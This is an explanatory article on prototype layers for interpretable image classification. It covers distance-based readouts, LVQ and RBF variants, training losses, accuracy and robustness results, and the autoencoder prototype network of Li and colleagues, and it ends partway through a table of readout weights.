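# Prototype layers for interpretable classification in deep neural networks

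## What a prototype layer computes

A prototype layer makes a neural network classify inputs by comparison. A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers, with constants learned from examples. A classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to a category. An ordinary classifier reduces the input to a list of numbers and computes weighted sums of them, but neither the numbers nor the weights mean much to a human reader. A prototype layer stores vectors (lists of numbers) called prototypes. If training goes well, each prototype represents a recognisable training example or part of one. The layer measures how close the input is to each prototype, and the network chooses a category from those measurements alone.

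The idea is a form of case-based reasoning, which means settling a new case by recalling similar old ones, as when a doctor remembers an earlier patient with the same rash. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built it into a deep network for images in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. They wanted a classifier whose explanation comes from the calculation itself.

### The numbers inside a network

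Activations are the numbers a layer outputs for a given input. They vary with the input even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, and most networks then pass that sum through a simple nonlinear function. Fleuret explains in the lecture notes *Convolutions* that the layer is called fully connected because every input influences every output. All these connections require many weights. By Fleuret's count, a layer that takes in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image and returns one of the same size would need about 39 billion.

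A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Its output, called a feature map, is a grid with a short vector of activations at each position. Each vector depends only on the patch of image around its position.

A vector of activations is a point in a space with one coordinate per activation. The network's internal vectors lie in its latent space, where training tends to place similar inputs near each other. This makes distance a much better measure of similarity in latent space than between raw images, where shifting a photograph of a sparrow slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel even though the bird is the same.

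### Encoder, prototype layer, readout

A network with a prototype layer has three stages. The first is the encoder f, which includes every layer before the prototype layer and turns an input x into activations z = f(x). The encoder can be as deep and opaque as any other network.

The prototype layer holds m prototypes, p₁ to pₘ, each with as many coordinates as the activations it is compared with. It outputs one number per prototype. In the network of Li and colleagues that number is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences coordinate by coordinate:

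‖z − pⱼ‖² = (z₁ − pⱼ₁)² + (z₂ − pⱼ₂)² + … + (z_q − pⱼ_q)²

The readout turns these m numbers into one score per class, usually by a weighted sum. Class scores at this point go by the name of logits. They can be negative and they need not add up to anything in particular, so a last function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. For logits v₁ to v_K,

P(class k) = exp(v_k) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(v_K))

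The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, derives this property.

Distances get smaller as the match gets better, so a class needs negative weights on the distances to its own prototypes. Many networks first convert each distance into a similarity score, which grows as the activations approach the prototype, so that a class can put positive weights on its own prototypes instead. According to *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), a prototype typical of a class traditionally gets a weight of around 1 for that class and below 0 for the others.

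These computations don't require the input to be a photograph of a digit or a bird. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) applies the same encoder, prototype layer and classification layer to geographical data.

### Two prototypes, worked through

In a simple example, an encoder outputs two numbers, and two classes, A and B, have one prototype each. The prototype for A is (1, 1) and the prototype for B is (4, 2). The encoder turns an input into the activations (1, 2).

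| Class | Prototype | Squared distance from (1, 2) | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0² + 1² = 1 | −1 | 0.9997 |
| B | (4, 2) | 3² + 0² = 9 | −9 | 0.0003 |

The readout here only negates each distance. Li and colleagues mention this as a special case of their network, in which each class has one prototype and the predicted class is always that of the nearest prototype. The probability of A is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−9)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−8)), or about 0.9997.

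The explanation can be read directly from the table. The network classed the input as A because it is closer to this example of A, at a squared distance of 1, than to this example of B, at 9. Li and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for handwritten digits, where an image counts as a 3 because it resembles a particular 3 from the training set. An ambiguous 9 should be close to prototypes of both 4 and 9, and a person looking at the two prototypes can see why the image was hard to classify.

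An input can be far from both prototypes and still be classified with near certainty. Suppose another input has activations (−20, 1). Its squared distances are 441 and 577, so the gap between the logits is 136, and the softmax gives A a probability that equals 1 to more than fifty decimal places. The input is far from the example of A, but even further from the example of B. An explanation that names the winning prototype and leaves out the distance can therefore make an outlier look like a typical member of the class.

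Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) showed in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* that a classifier of this form is equivalent to a linear one. The squared distance expands to z·z − 2p·z + p·p, where the dot means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The term z·z is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. After the sign flip, each class's score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights 2p, plus the constant −p·p. In the example, A scores 2 + 4 − 2 = 4 and B scores 8 + 8 − 20 = −4, so the gap is again 8.

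With one prototype per class, the prototype layer and its readout can compute only functions that a fully connected layer could also compute. The benefit is that the weights are now the coordinates of a point in the latent space, so one can inspect what lies near that point.

### Why build the explanation in

The usual alternative to a prototype layer is post-hoc explanation, which means training the classifier first and explaining it afterwards. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls post-hoc methods passive because they start from a finished network. It calls methods that change the architecture or the training active, so a prototype layer is an active method.

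Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the digit network, made the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her argument is mostly about explanations that are themselves simple models, fitted to imitate a complicated one. The simple model must differ from the complicated one somewhere, because otherwise nobody would need the complicated one. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell which cases those are.

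An imitation that closely agrees with a model may still not explain it, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Suppose it uses age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the data she worked with, so an imitation that relies on race could reproduce the predictions quite well and still be wrong about how the model made them.

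Heatmaps show which region of an image the network's evidence came from, but not how the network used it. Rudin shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly identical.

The distances in a prototype layer's explanation are the same numbers the network uses to compute the class scores. Rudin calls them "the actual computations of the model", so readers don't have to trust a second model to explain the first. If one distance changes, a reader can work out by hand how much the scores change.

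This advantage is real but narrower than the slogan "interpretable by design" suggests. The argument about imitations does not apply to every explanation produced after training. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) describes a line of work that proves statements about a finished network, for instance that it will assign the same class to any image that shares particular pixels. Such a statement is true of the network without being a copy of it. However, these proofs require heavy computation, and a list of pixels does not explain much to a person.

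The bigger limitation is that the built-in explanation begins at z, the encoder's output. It explains the step from (1, 2) to class A, but not why the encoder put this input at (1, 2). A person who sees the input and the prototype side by side will supply a reason, perhaps that both birds have a yellow throat, when the encoder may have responded to the background. Zhang and colleagues rank four kinds of explanation by explanatory power and put examples last, behind logical rules, accounts of what hidden units represent, and scores for input features. That seems fair for an example on its own, but a prototype layer does somewhat better because it also provides the distances and the weights.

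A network with hundreds of prototypes will show only the top few, so the reader sees only part of the calculation. Soria and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Their hypothetical network uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins, each standing for a part such as a beak or a neck patch. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity score found anywhere in the image. The two images below differ only in how well they match the first two prototypes, both typical of emperors.

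| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest | Emperor total | Royal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | | |
| First image | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 47 | 115 |
| Second image | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 137 | 115 |

The royal beak is the strongest match in both images, with a score of 8 each time. An explanation that shows only the strongest match would be "because of this royal beak" for both, even though the network calls the second bird an emperor. The full list of scores and weights completely accounts for the readout, but the strongest match alone does not determine the predicted class. Soria and colleagues propose adding prototypes to the explanation until it guarantees the predicted class.

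### Other things called prototypes

The word "prototype" has several meanings in machine learning, as Li and colleagues complain. They use it to mean something very close or identical to a training example. This is the sense that matters for explanation, because "it looks like this one" requires an actual example to point to. Learning vector quantization, a family of classifiers older than deep learning, also learns reference vectors and assigns each input the class of the nearest one.

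In few-shot learning, where the task is to recognise new classes from a handful of examples each, "prototype" has a different meaning. Snell and colleagues run a class's examples through the encoder and use the average of the resulting vectors as the class's prototype. They then classify a new input with the same softmax over negative distances as in the worked example, so the difference in meaning doesn't show in the formulas.

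The difference is where the vector comes from. Suppose class A has two examples, which the encoder places at (0, 0) and (2, 2). Their average is (1, 1), the prototype used above, but neither example is at that point. If a class has only one example, the prototype is that example's vector. Snell and colleagues also handle classes with no examples, computing the prototype from a description of the class. This is not a flaw in their method, which they designed for accuracy on scarce data, but a picture of such a prototype, if one could make it, would not generally look like a natural image.

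### Grounding

A learned prototype starts out as a list of numbers. In the digit network of Li and colleagues, each prototype has 40 coordinates, and no one can recognize a handwritten 3 from them. Grounding ties the vector to something a person can inspect. Li and colleagues do this by training a decoder, a second network that turns latent vectors back into images, and running the prototypes through it. Another grounding method, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded training example or part of one.

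Without grounding, the classifier and its distances are unchanged, but the explanation is reduced to "classed as A because the squared distance to vector 1 is 1", which is useless to a reader. Loose grounding is arguably worse because it looks like an explanation. Suppose the training example of B nearest to the prototype (4, 2) is at (3, 4), a squared distance of 5 away, and someone displays that example as the prototype without moving the vector. The reader would then think the network compared the input with that example, when it actually compared the input with (4, 2).

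## Prototypes in place of the last fully connected layer

The simplest way to add a prototype layer is to put it in place of the last fully connected layer of an ordinary classifier. The encoder stays the same, and the network compares the encoder's activations with one or more prototypes per class. In *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018) showed that this swap changes little in the mathematics.

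### Early prototype classifiers

Teuvo Kohonen introduced learning vector quantization (LVQ) in 1988. LVQ gives each input the class of the nearest prototype, so the prototypes divide the space into cells, and every point in a cell gets the same class. Later versions replaced Kohonen's heuristic rules for moving the prototypes during training with a loss, a number that training is meant to minimize.

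The early versions compared raw inputs with prototypes directly, without an encoder, so a prototype for handwritten digits was a grid of pixels that anyone could look at. Comparing raw inputs also made them less accurate, because distances between raw images are a poor guide to what the images show.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks date from the same year. An RBF network turns the distance between its input and each stored vector, called a centroid, into a similarity score, typically exp(−d/σ), where d is the squared distance and σ sets how quickly the score falls as distance grows. Each class score is a weighted sum of these similarity scores, and the centroids don't belong to particular classes. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) compares a dozen prototype networks and finds that most amount to an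 encoder followed by an RBF network.

LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998 that read handwritten digits, has been counted as the first network with prototypes in place of the last fully connected layer. Its second-to-last layer produced 84 activations. The output layer held one vector of 84 numbers for each class and computed the squared distance from the activations to each vector, so the smallest output marked the best match. The designers set these vectors by hand, drawing a stylised picture of each character on a bitmap 7 pixels wide and 12 high, with every pixel set to +1 or −1. They kept the vectors fixed, at least at first. Characters that people confuse, such as a capital O and a zero, got similar pictures so that a later stage could use context to choose between them. LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the test digits.

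LeNet-5's prototypes are easy to recognise because people drew them. The encoder was trained to turn a scanned 3 into something close to the drawn 3. Prototypes that are learned during training have no such simple link to a picture.

### The distance as a weighted sum

Saralajew and colleagues proposed learning the prototypes and the encoder together. They start from the previous section's expansion of the squared distance, z·z − 2p·z + p·p. With the prototypes as the rows of a matrix P, one formula gives all the distances at once:

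d = −2Pz + b, where bⱼ = z·z + pⱼ·pⱼ

A fully connected layer computes Az + b, which has the same form, but it learns A and b freely, whereas in a prototype layer they follow from the prototypes and the input. The product form also uses less memory than subtracting every prototype from the activations in parallel, because it only needs copies of the single number z·z rather than a copy of the activations for each prototype.

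A variant called generalized matrix LVQ also learns how to measure distance. It multiplies the difference between input and prototype by a learned matrix Ω before computing its length, so some directions count more than others. Saralajew and colleagues instead place the prototypes in the space after the multiplication, which gives ‖Ωz − p‖². The product Ωz is a fully connected layer without a bias term, and the distance to p is a second layer of the kind just described. For example, if Ω keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, the activations (1, 2) become 1, and only differences in the first coordinate matter.

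Adding constants and a nonlinear function after Ω gives the model the same structure as an ordinary two-layer network. Without the nonlinear function, the two layers are no more powerful than one. The squared length of Ωz is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a single layer with weights 2Ωᵀp.

The previous section's classifier, which has one prototype per class and no Ω, is linear because of the same cancellation. LeNet-5 is even simpler because each of its hand-drawn vectors has 84 entries of +1 or −1. They all have squared length 84, so the nearest vector is the one with the largest dot product. *Interpreting What Typical Fault Signals Look Like via Prototype-matching* (2024) derives the same equivalence for a network that diagnoses gearbox faults.

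Because of this equivalence, different prototypes can give the same probabilities, so a classifier's predictions cannot establish that a prototype is typical of its class. In the previous section's example, the prototypes are (1, 1) for class A and (4, 2) for class B. Moving both by (1, −3) puts them at (2, −2) and (5, −1). The squared distances from the activations (1, 2) are now 17 and 25, and the gap between the logits is still 8. The gap stays the same for every input because the shift is at right angles to the line between the prototypes. The two classifiers therefore always give identical probabilities, even though one compares the input with (1, 1) for class A and the other with (2, −2). Ten prototypes in a latent space with 64 coordinates leave at least 55 independent directions for such a shift.

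The rewriting usually works in reverse too. If the latent space has at least as many coordinates as there are classes, prototypes can almost always reproduce the probabilities from an ordinary trained classifier's last layer exactly. Nearly every image classifier can therefore be described as comparing its input with one point per class, but people don't consider these classifiers interpretable for that reason. The distance formula helps a reader understand a classifier only if something else keeps the prototypes close to recognisable examples.

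### More than one prototype per class

Suppose class A gets a second prototype at (7, 3), so that B's prototype at (4, 2) lies halfway between A's two prototypes. On the line between A's prototypes, the nearest-prototype rule assigns inputs near either end to A and inputs near the middle to B. A single fully connected layer with one output per class cannot do this. The difference between two of its logits changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so if A's logit is higher than B's at both ends, it is also higher in the middle.

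When a class has several prototypes, the extra power comes from picking the nearest one. The term z·z still cancels, and each class's score is the largest value of 2p·z − p·p among its prototypes. A fully connected layer with one output per prototype, followed by a maximum within each class, would compute the same thing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* that the boundary between any two prototypes is still flat. A class with several prototypes therefore has a boundary made of flat pieces.

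If the network instead adds up raw squared distances with learned weights, as the digit network of Li and colleagues does, the z·z terms cancel only when the weights have the same total for every class. Otherwise, the boundaries between classes are curved.

The sum also blends the prototypes together. Give A's two prototypes a weight of −1 each, and A's score works out as

−‖z − (1, 1)‖² − ‖z − (7, 3)‖² = −2‖z − (4, 2)‖² − 20

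This score is highest at (4, 2), the location of B's prototype. If B's prototype also has a weight of −1, an input that exactly matches A's first prototype scores −40 for A and −10 for B. Training can find better weights. For instance, adding the squared distance to B's prototype to A's score with a weight of +3 changes the score to ‖z − (4, 2)‖² − 20. But an input is then classified as A because it is far from B's prototype, whether or not it is near an example of A. However many prototypes there are, a weighted sum of raw squared distances depends only on the distance to a single point, the weighted average of the prototypes. If the weights add up to zero, there is no such point.

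The exponential in an RBF network prevents this blending. The similarity score for a centroid is close to zero except near that centroid, so a class can have a high score near either of two centroids and a low score between them.

Learned weights can still mislead a reader, as Saralajew and colleagues showed in 2024. If the weights are unconstrained, a weak match with a large weight can count for more than a strong match with a small one. They examined PIPNet, a bird classifier whose prototypes stand for parts of the image. Its weights averaged 14.1 for blue jays and 8.7 for green jays, so the same similarity added more to the blue jay score. PIPNet also mistook a fish crow for a raven. The best-matching prototype, a patch of feathers, correctly indicated a crow, but a hooked beak that matched less well had a larger weight. They consider it misleading to call deep prototype networks interpretable,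 and accept "partially interpretable" at most, for the last step alone. That description roughly fits this design, even when the weights don't cause such problems.

### Two training losses

Saralajew, Rees and colleagues describe two losses for an LVQ layer. Generalized LVQ uses the squared distance d⁺ to the nearest prototype of the right class and the squared distance d⁻ to the nearest prototype of any wrong class:

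loss = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier is right. With the original two prototypes and A as the correct class, the activations (1, 2) give (1 − 9) / (1 + 9) = −0.8.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each number in the direction that lowers the loss. Here it pulls the nearest prototype of the right class towards the activations and pushes the nearest prototype of a wrong class away. The pull is proportional to d⁻ and the push to d⁺, so a correctly classified example mostly attracts its own prototype. One step with a learning rate of 1 would move A's prototype from (1, 1) to (1, 1.36) and B's from (4, 2) to (4.12, 2). The other prototypes don't move.

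Robust soft LVQ treats each prototype as the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of data and maximises the probability of the correct labels. In a network, this means applying a softmax to the negative squared distances and training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Each update now moves every prototype. Those of the correct class move towards the activations, and the others move away by an amount that depends on the probability assigned to them. In the example, B's probability is only 0.0003, so the same step would move neither prototype by more than about 0.002. Yang and colleagues, who use an equivalent loss, say that it converges faster than losses that update two prototypes at a time.

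The push away from the wrong prototypes keeps training from settling on a useless solution. LeNet-5's designers noted that if the loss is only the distance to the right prototype, and the prototypes can move, then all the prototypes can become the same vector and the encoder can output that vector for every image. Every distance is then zero, so the loss is minimized even though the network can't tell the classes apart.

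The two losses also push the activations toward different values. The outlier from the previous section, with activations (−20, 1), illustrates this. In the table, A is again the correct class.

| Activations | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Generalized LVQ loss | Robust soft LVQ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 9 | −0.80 | 0.0003 |
| (−20, 1) | 441 | 577 | −0.13 | practically 0 |

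The soft loss is lower for the outlier. Its gradient moves the activations in the direction from B's prototype to A's, and continues to do so after they pass A's prototype, because the gap between the logits grows without limit. The generalized LVQ loss reaches its minimum of −1 only when the activations coincide with the correct prototype. It also distinguishes between the equivalent pairs of prototypes above. For the shifted pair (2, −2) and (5, −1), the loss at (1, 2) rises from −0.8 to −0.19.

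Yang and colleagues fix the soft loss by adding the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class, weighted by a constant, which pulls activations and prototype together. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues recommend a similar term, warning that prototypes trained together with an encoder can stop being typical of their class, because a prototype outside the cloud of its own examples sometimes gives a better boundary. This can also happen in plain LVQ, so the choice of loss reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

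### Accuracy

If a prototype layer is essentially a fully connected layer, replacing one with the other should barely affect accuracy. The 2018 proposal contains only a few preliminary results. A small network reached 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A larger one, with a robust soft LVQ layer, reached 67.4% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Replacing the fully connected layer removed a quarter of the larger network's parameters, but there is no accuracy figure for the original network to compare with.

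Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) make that comparison in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They trained an encoder with an ordinary linear layer, froze the encoder, and fitted two alternatives on the same activations: a generalized LVQ layer with one prototype per class, and a linear support vector machine, which places its boundaries to leave a wide gap between classes. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette are sets of colour photographs with ten classes each.

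| Last layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 98.24% | 78.97% | 73.20% |
| Support vector machine | 98.34% | 78.79% | 78.14% |
| Generalized LVQ | 97.82% | 79.18% | 76.40% |

The prototype layer lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point on the first two datasets. On Imagenette, its accuracy is between those of the other two methods. All three methods are linear classifiers of the activations, so the differences come from how the weights were chosen.

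Khan and colleagues also ground their prototypes in an unusual way. Each prototype starts as a random training image, training adjusts its pixels, and the encoder turns the result into a latent vector. The prototype can therefore always be viewed as an image, but it is less clear how much that image explains. Small changes to pixels can move an image a long way in latent space, so a prototype could still look like a particular dog while the encoder maps it somewhere quite different.

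Restricting the readout can reduce accuracy much more. Saralajew and colleagues (2024) replaced PIPNet's readout with one whose weights for each class are positive and add up to 1, so that a class can't get a higher score just by having larger weights. On CUB, a benchmark of 200 bird species, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 28.6%. When they also counted the absence of a part as evidence, accuracy rose to 87.8%. For example, the lack of a cardinal's broad beak is evidence for a different red bird. These networks compare activations with prototypes using normalised dot products, because the exponential scores of an RBF network would not train reliably on a deep encoder.

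### Resistance to altered inputs

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, meant to make the classifier err. Prototype classifiers are reputed to resist such attacks, which is partly true of those that work directly on pixels. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked several of these on MNIST. The last column below gives accuracy when an attacker could use the best of six attacks and change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

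| Classifier | Prototypes per class | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | none | 99% | 50% |
| Generalized LVQ | 1 | 83% | 49% |
| Generalized LVQ | 128 | 95% | 68% |
| Generalized matrix LVQ | 1 | 88% | 3% |
| Generalized matrix LVQ | 49 | 93% | 3% |

With 128 prototypes per class, generalized LVQ withstood these attacks better than the convolutional network did. But when attackers could alter every pixel by up to 0.3, generalized LVQ's accuracy fell to 5%, while a network trained on such attacks was still 93% accurate.

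The learned-metric version did worst, although it uses the same loss. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the space in which the loss creates a safety margin. Plain LVQ keeps the decision boundary away from the examples in pixel space, where the attacker makes changes. The learned-metric version does so in a space transformed by a learned matrix, which can stretch some directions so much that a tiny change in pixels becomes a large change there. A deep encoder can stretch distances far more than this matrix, which is a single linear layer.

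The margin of a nearest-prototype classifier is half the difference between the unsquared distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest right one. For the activations (1, 2), those distances are 3 and 1, so no change shorter than 1 can alter the predicted class. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) goes further and computes the smallest change that would alter it.

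With an encoder, the guarantee covers changes to the activations but not to the image. Khan and colleagues prove that if the encoder stretches distances around an input by at most a factor L, a margin of ε in latent space guarantees a margin of ε/L in the input space. With L = 10, the margin of 1 would shrink to 0.1. To encourage a small L, they add random noise to each image during training and penalise the encoder whenever the activations move too far.

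The special training helped a lot on MNIST. When attackers could change every pixel by up to 0.2, generalized LVQ on the specially trained encoder kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three kinds of last layer on the ordinary encoder, including prototypes, fell to nearly zero. The training worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it made no difference to the average size of the smallest change that would flip the class, and on Imagenette it cut the prototype layer's accuracy on unaltered images from 76.4% to 67.2%. The theorem does not certify any of these networks, because the encoders broke the limit on L for 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

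Khan and colleagues also found that the prototype layer on an ordinary encoder resisted attacks better than the other two layers. On MNIST, flipping the class took an average change of 1.57, compared with 0.91 for both alternatives. All three classifiers are linear in the activations, so the distance computation doesn't explain the gap. Better-placed boundaries could explain it. The attacks may also have been weaker against prototypes, because some of them used the generalized LVQ loss for the prototype layer and cross-entropy for the others.

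### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that measures distances should be able to detect an input that is far from all its prototypes. LeNet-5 used a distance-based output layer partly so that it could reject marks that were not characters. The softmax over negative squared distances loses this information because z·z, the squared distance of the activations from the origin, is the same for every class and cancels. This is why the outlier at (−20, 1) is classified as A with near certainty.

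An RBF network keeps the information. Suppose each class puts a weight of 10 on the score exp(−d) of its own prototype. The activations (1, 2) then give logits of 3.68 and 0.001, and a probability of about 0.975 for A. For the outlier, both scores are practically zero, so each class gets a probability of about one half. Saralajew and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that RBF networks in general have low confidence far from all their centroids. The other remedy, which Saralajew, Rees and colleagues tried in 2018, is to read the distances directly and reject any input farther than a certain radius from every prototype.

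Both remedies depend on the encoder placing unfamiliar inputs far from the prototypes, but training it to classify doesn't ensure this. An encoder trained to tell dogs from cats can discard the features that distinguish a lorry from both, and then map the lorry close to the dogs. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) calls this feature collapse. Its method combines RBF outputs with a penalty that keeps the encoder sensitive to changes in the input. On some difficult pairs of datasets, it detected unfamiliar images as well as or better than a group of separately trained networks, the standard method, which requires more computation. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) argues that one RBF layer on top of an ordinary encoder is still prone to collapse, and proposes using several such layers.

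In practice, few people use prototypes to detect or reject unknown inputs. Only four of the 101 core studies in *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, do so explicitly. A scan from an unfamiliar machine, or of a rare disease, may resemble none of the stored prototypes, but a network that has no way to reject the scan can still assign it to the nearest one. The survey leaves open whether interpretable prototype networks can learn to abstain in such cases without making their explanations worse.

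## A prototype layer on an autoencoder's code

The digit network of Li and colleagues uses an autoencoder to tie its prototypes to recognisable examples. In an autoencoder, one network (the encoder) learns to compress an image into a code, and another (the decoder) learns to rebuild the image from that code. The same decoder also turns the prototypes into images.

### From 784 pixels to 40 numbers

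An MNIST digit is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. The encoder has four convolutional layers, each of which roughly halves the width and height, from 28 to 14, 7, 4 and 2. The last layer outputs ten 2 by 2 feature maps, which are laid end to end to give a code of 40 numbers. The decoder goes through the same sizes in reverse, with its own weights.

The network has 15 prototypes for the ten digits, none of them assigned to a class in advance. The readout, a learned 10-by-15 weight matrix, turns the 15 squared distances into ten logits.

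The prototype layer compares one list of 40 numbers with another and does not use their arrangement in the 2 by 2 grid, so it would work the same way if a fully connected encoder had produced the list. Li and colleagues note that in 2006 Hinton and Salakhutdinov used a fully connected autoencoder to reconstruct MNIST digits well from very short codes. Li and colleagues chose convolutional layers because these tend to extract less redundant features from images.

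The encoder ends with a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Every code therefore lies inside a 40-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and training can start with 15 random points in that cube. The more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, sets no upper limit, so the starting points would have to cover a much larger region. Li and colleagues expected training to take longer to converge in that case. The sigmoid also keeps the squared distance between any two codes below 40, so no image can have a code as far out as the earlier outlier at (−20, 1).

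### Four losses

Training adjusts the encoder, decoder, prototypes and readout weights together to minimise E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂. Li and colleagues set λ, λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.05 for the digits. In the formulas, f is the encoder, g is the decoder, xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its label, and pⱼ is one of m prototypes.

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| E | −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ given xᵢ) | Classification error (cross-entropy) |
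| R | (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖² | Difference between each image and its rebuilt copy |
| R₁ | (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖² | Distance from each prototype to the nearest training code |
| R₂ | (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖² | Distance from each training code to the nearest prototype |

E trains the network to classify accurately, and R trains the decoder to reconstruct images from their codes. R₁ keeps each prototype close to the code of a real image, so that the prototype should decode to something like that image. The decoder learns only from the codes of real images, so it may produce anything for a point far from all of them. R₂ spreads the prototypes out so that every image has one nearby that can be used to explain its classification.

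For example, suppose three training images have the codes (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4), and the prototypes are (1, 1) and (4, 2), as before. The nearest code to the first prototype is at a squared distance of 1, and the nearest to the second is at 4, so R₁ = 2.5. The images are at squared distances of 1, 1 and 4 from their nearest prototypes, so R₂ = 2. Moving both prototypes to (1, 2) would reduce R₁ to zero, but R₂ would rise to 5 because the third image would have no prototype near it. R₂ can't replace R₁, because it doesn't penalize an extra prototype that is far from every image. Adding a third prototype at (50, 50) would leave R₂ unchanged, and the decoder could produce a meaningless image from it.

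These two terms also remove much of the freedom to move the prototypes without changing the predictions. In the previous section, the prototypes (2, −2) and (5, −1) gave exactly the same probabilities as the original pair, but with the three codes above, switching to them raises R₁ from 2.5 to 11.

The network is trained by gradient descent on random minibatches of 250 images. E, R and R₂ are averages over images, so a minibatch gives a fair estimate of each. R₁ contains a minimum over all the images, so computing it exactly would require encoding all 55,000 training images at every step. Li and colleagues take the minimum over the current minibatch instead. The code nearest to a prototype in a minibatch is usually further away than the nearest in the full training set, and it changes from step to step. A prototype therefore probably settles among several similar examples, which falls slightly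 short of the stated aim of being very close or identical to one.

### Accuracy

The network classified 99.22% of the MNIST test digits correctly after 1,500 passes through the training data. Li and colleagues compared it with two variants. One had a fully connected layer with 15 outputs in place of the prototype layer and reached 99.24%. The other also had no decoder and used ReLU throughout, which made it an ordinary convolutional network, and reached 99.23%. The highest and lowest accuracies differ by two of the 10,000 test images.

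A second dataset contains computer-drawn cars seen from 11 angles, and the task is to name the angle. With 11 prototypes, the network scored 93.5%. A version without the decoder, and with a fully connected layer in place of the prototypes, scored 94.2%, a difference of one of the 154 test images. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes, the network scored 89.95%. Published results for convolutional networks of similar size ranged from 87.6% to 92.5%.

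These were respectable results in 2017. They show that the design reduced accuracy very little on these easy datasets, but not how well it would work on photographs.

### What the decoder draws

The decoded MNIST prototypes are sharp and mostly look like real handwriting. Three are 6s that differ in slant and in where the loop closes, and two are 3s with different curves. The decoder is accurate enough for these images to be useful. Its squared error per training image averages 4.22 over 784 pixels, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

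Li and colleagues used the cars to find out what R₁ and R₂ contribute. When they removed both terms, or R₁ alone, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without R₂, the prototypes failed to cover the range of cars, and some were nearly alike. These results match what the formulas predict, although they were judged by eye.

With all four terms in place, every car prototype has the same average colour, and the clothing prototypes lack stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that colour doesn't matter for classifying a car's angle, and that outline matters more than detail for classifying clothes. That may be right, but averaging would produce the same pictures. A prototype that sits among a red, a blue and a white car may well decode to a blend of their colours, whether or not the classifier ignores colour. The reconstruction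 loss even pushes the encoder to keep colour in the code, where it can affect the distances.

### Reading the weights

The picture of a prototype doesn't settle which class it supports. That depends on the readout weights. For five of the 15 prototypes, the table gives the weights for five of the ten digit classes, rounded to one decimal place:

| Decoded picture | Class 0 | Class 2 | Class 6 | Class 7 | Class 8 |
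|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | −22.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | −5.5 | 2.4 | −11.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | −13.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
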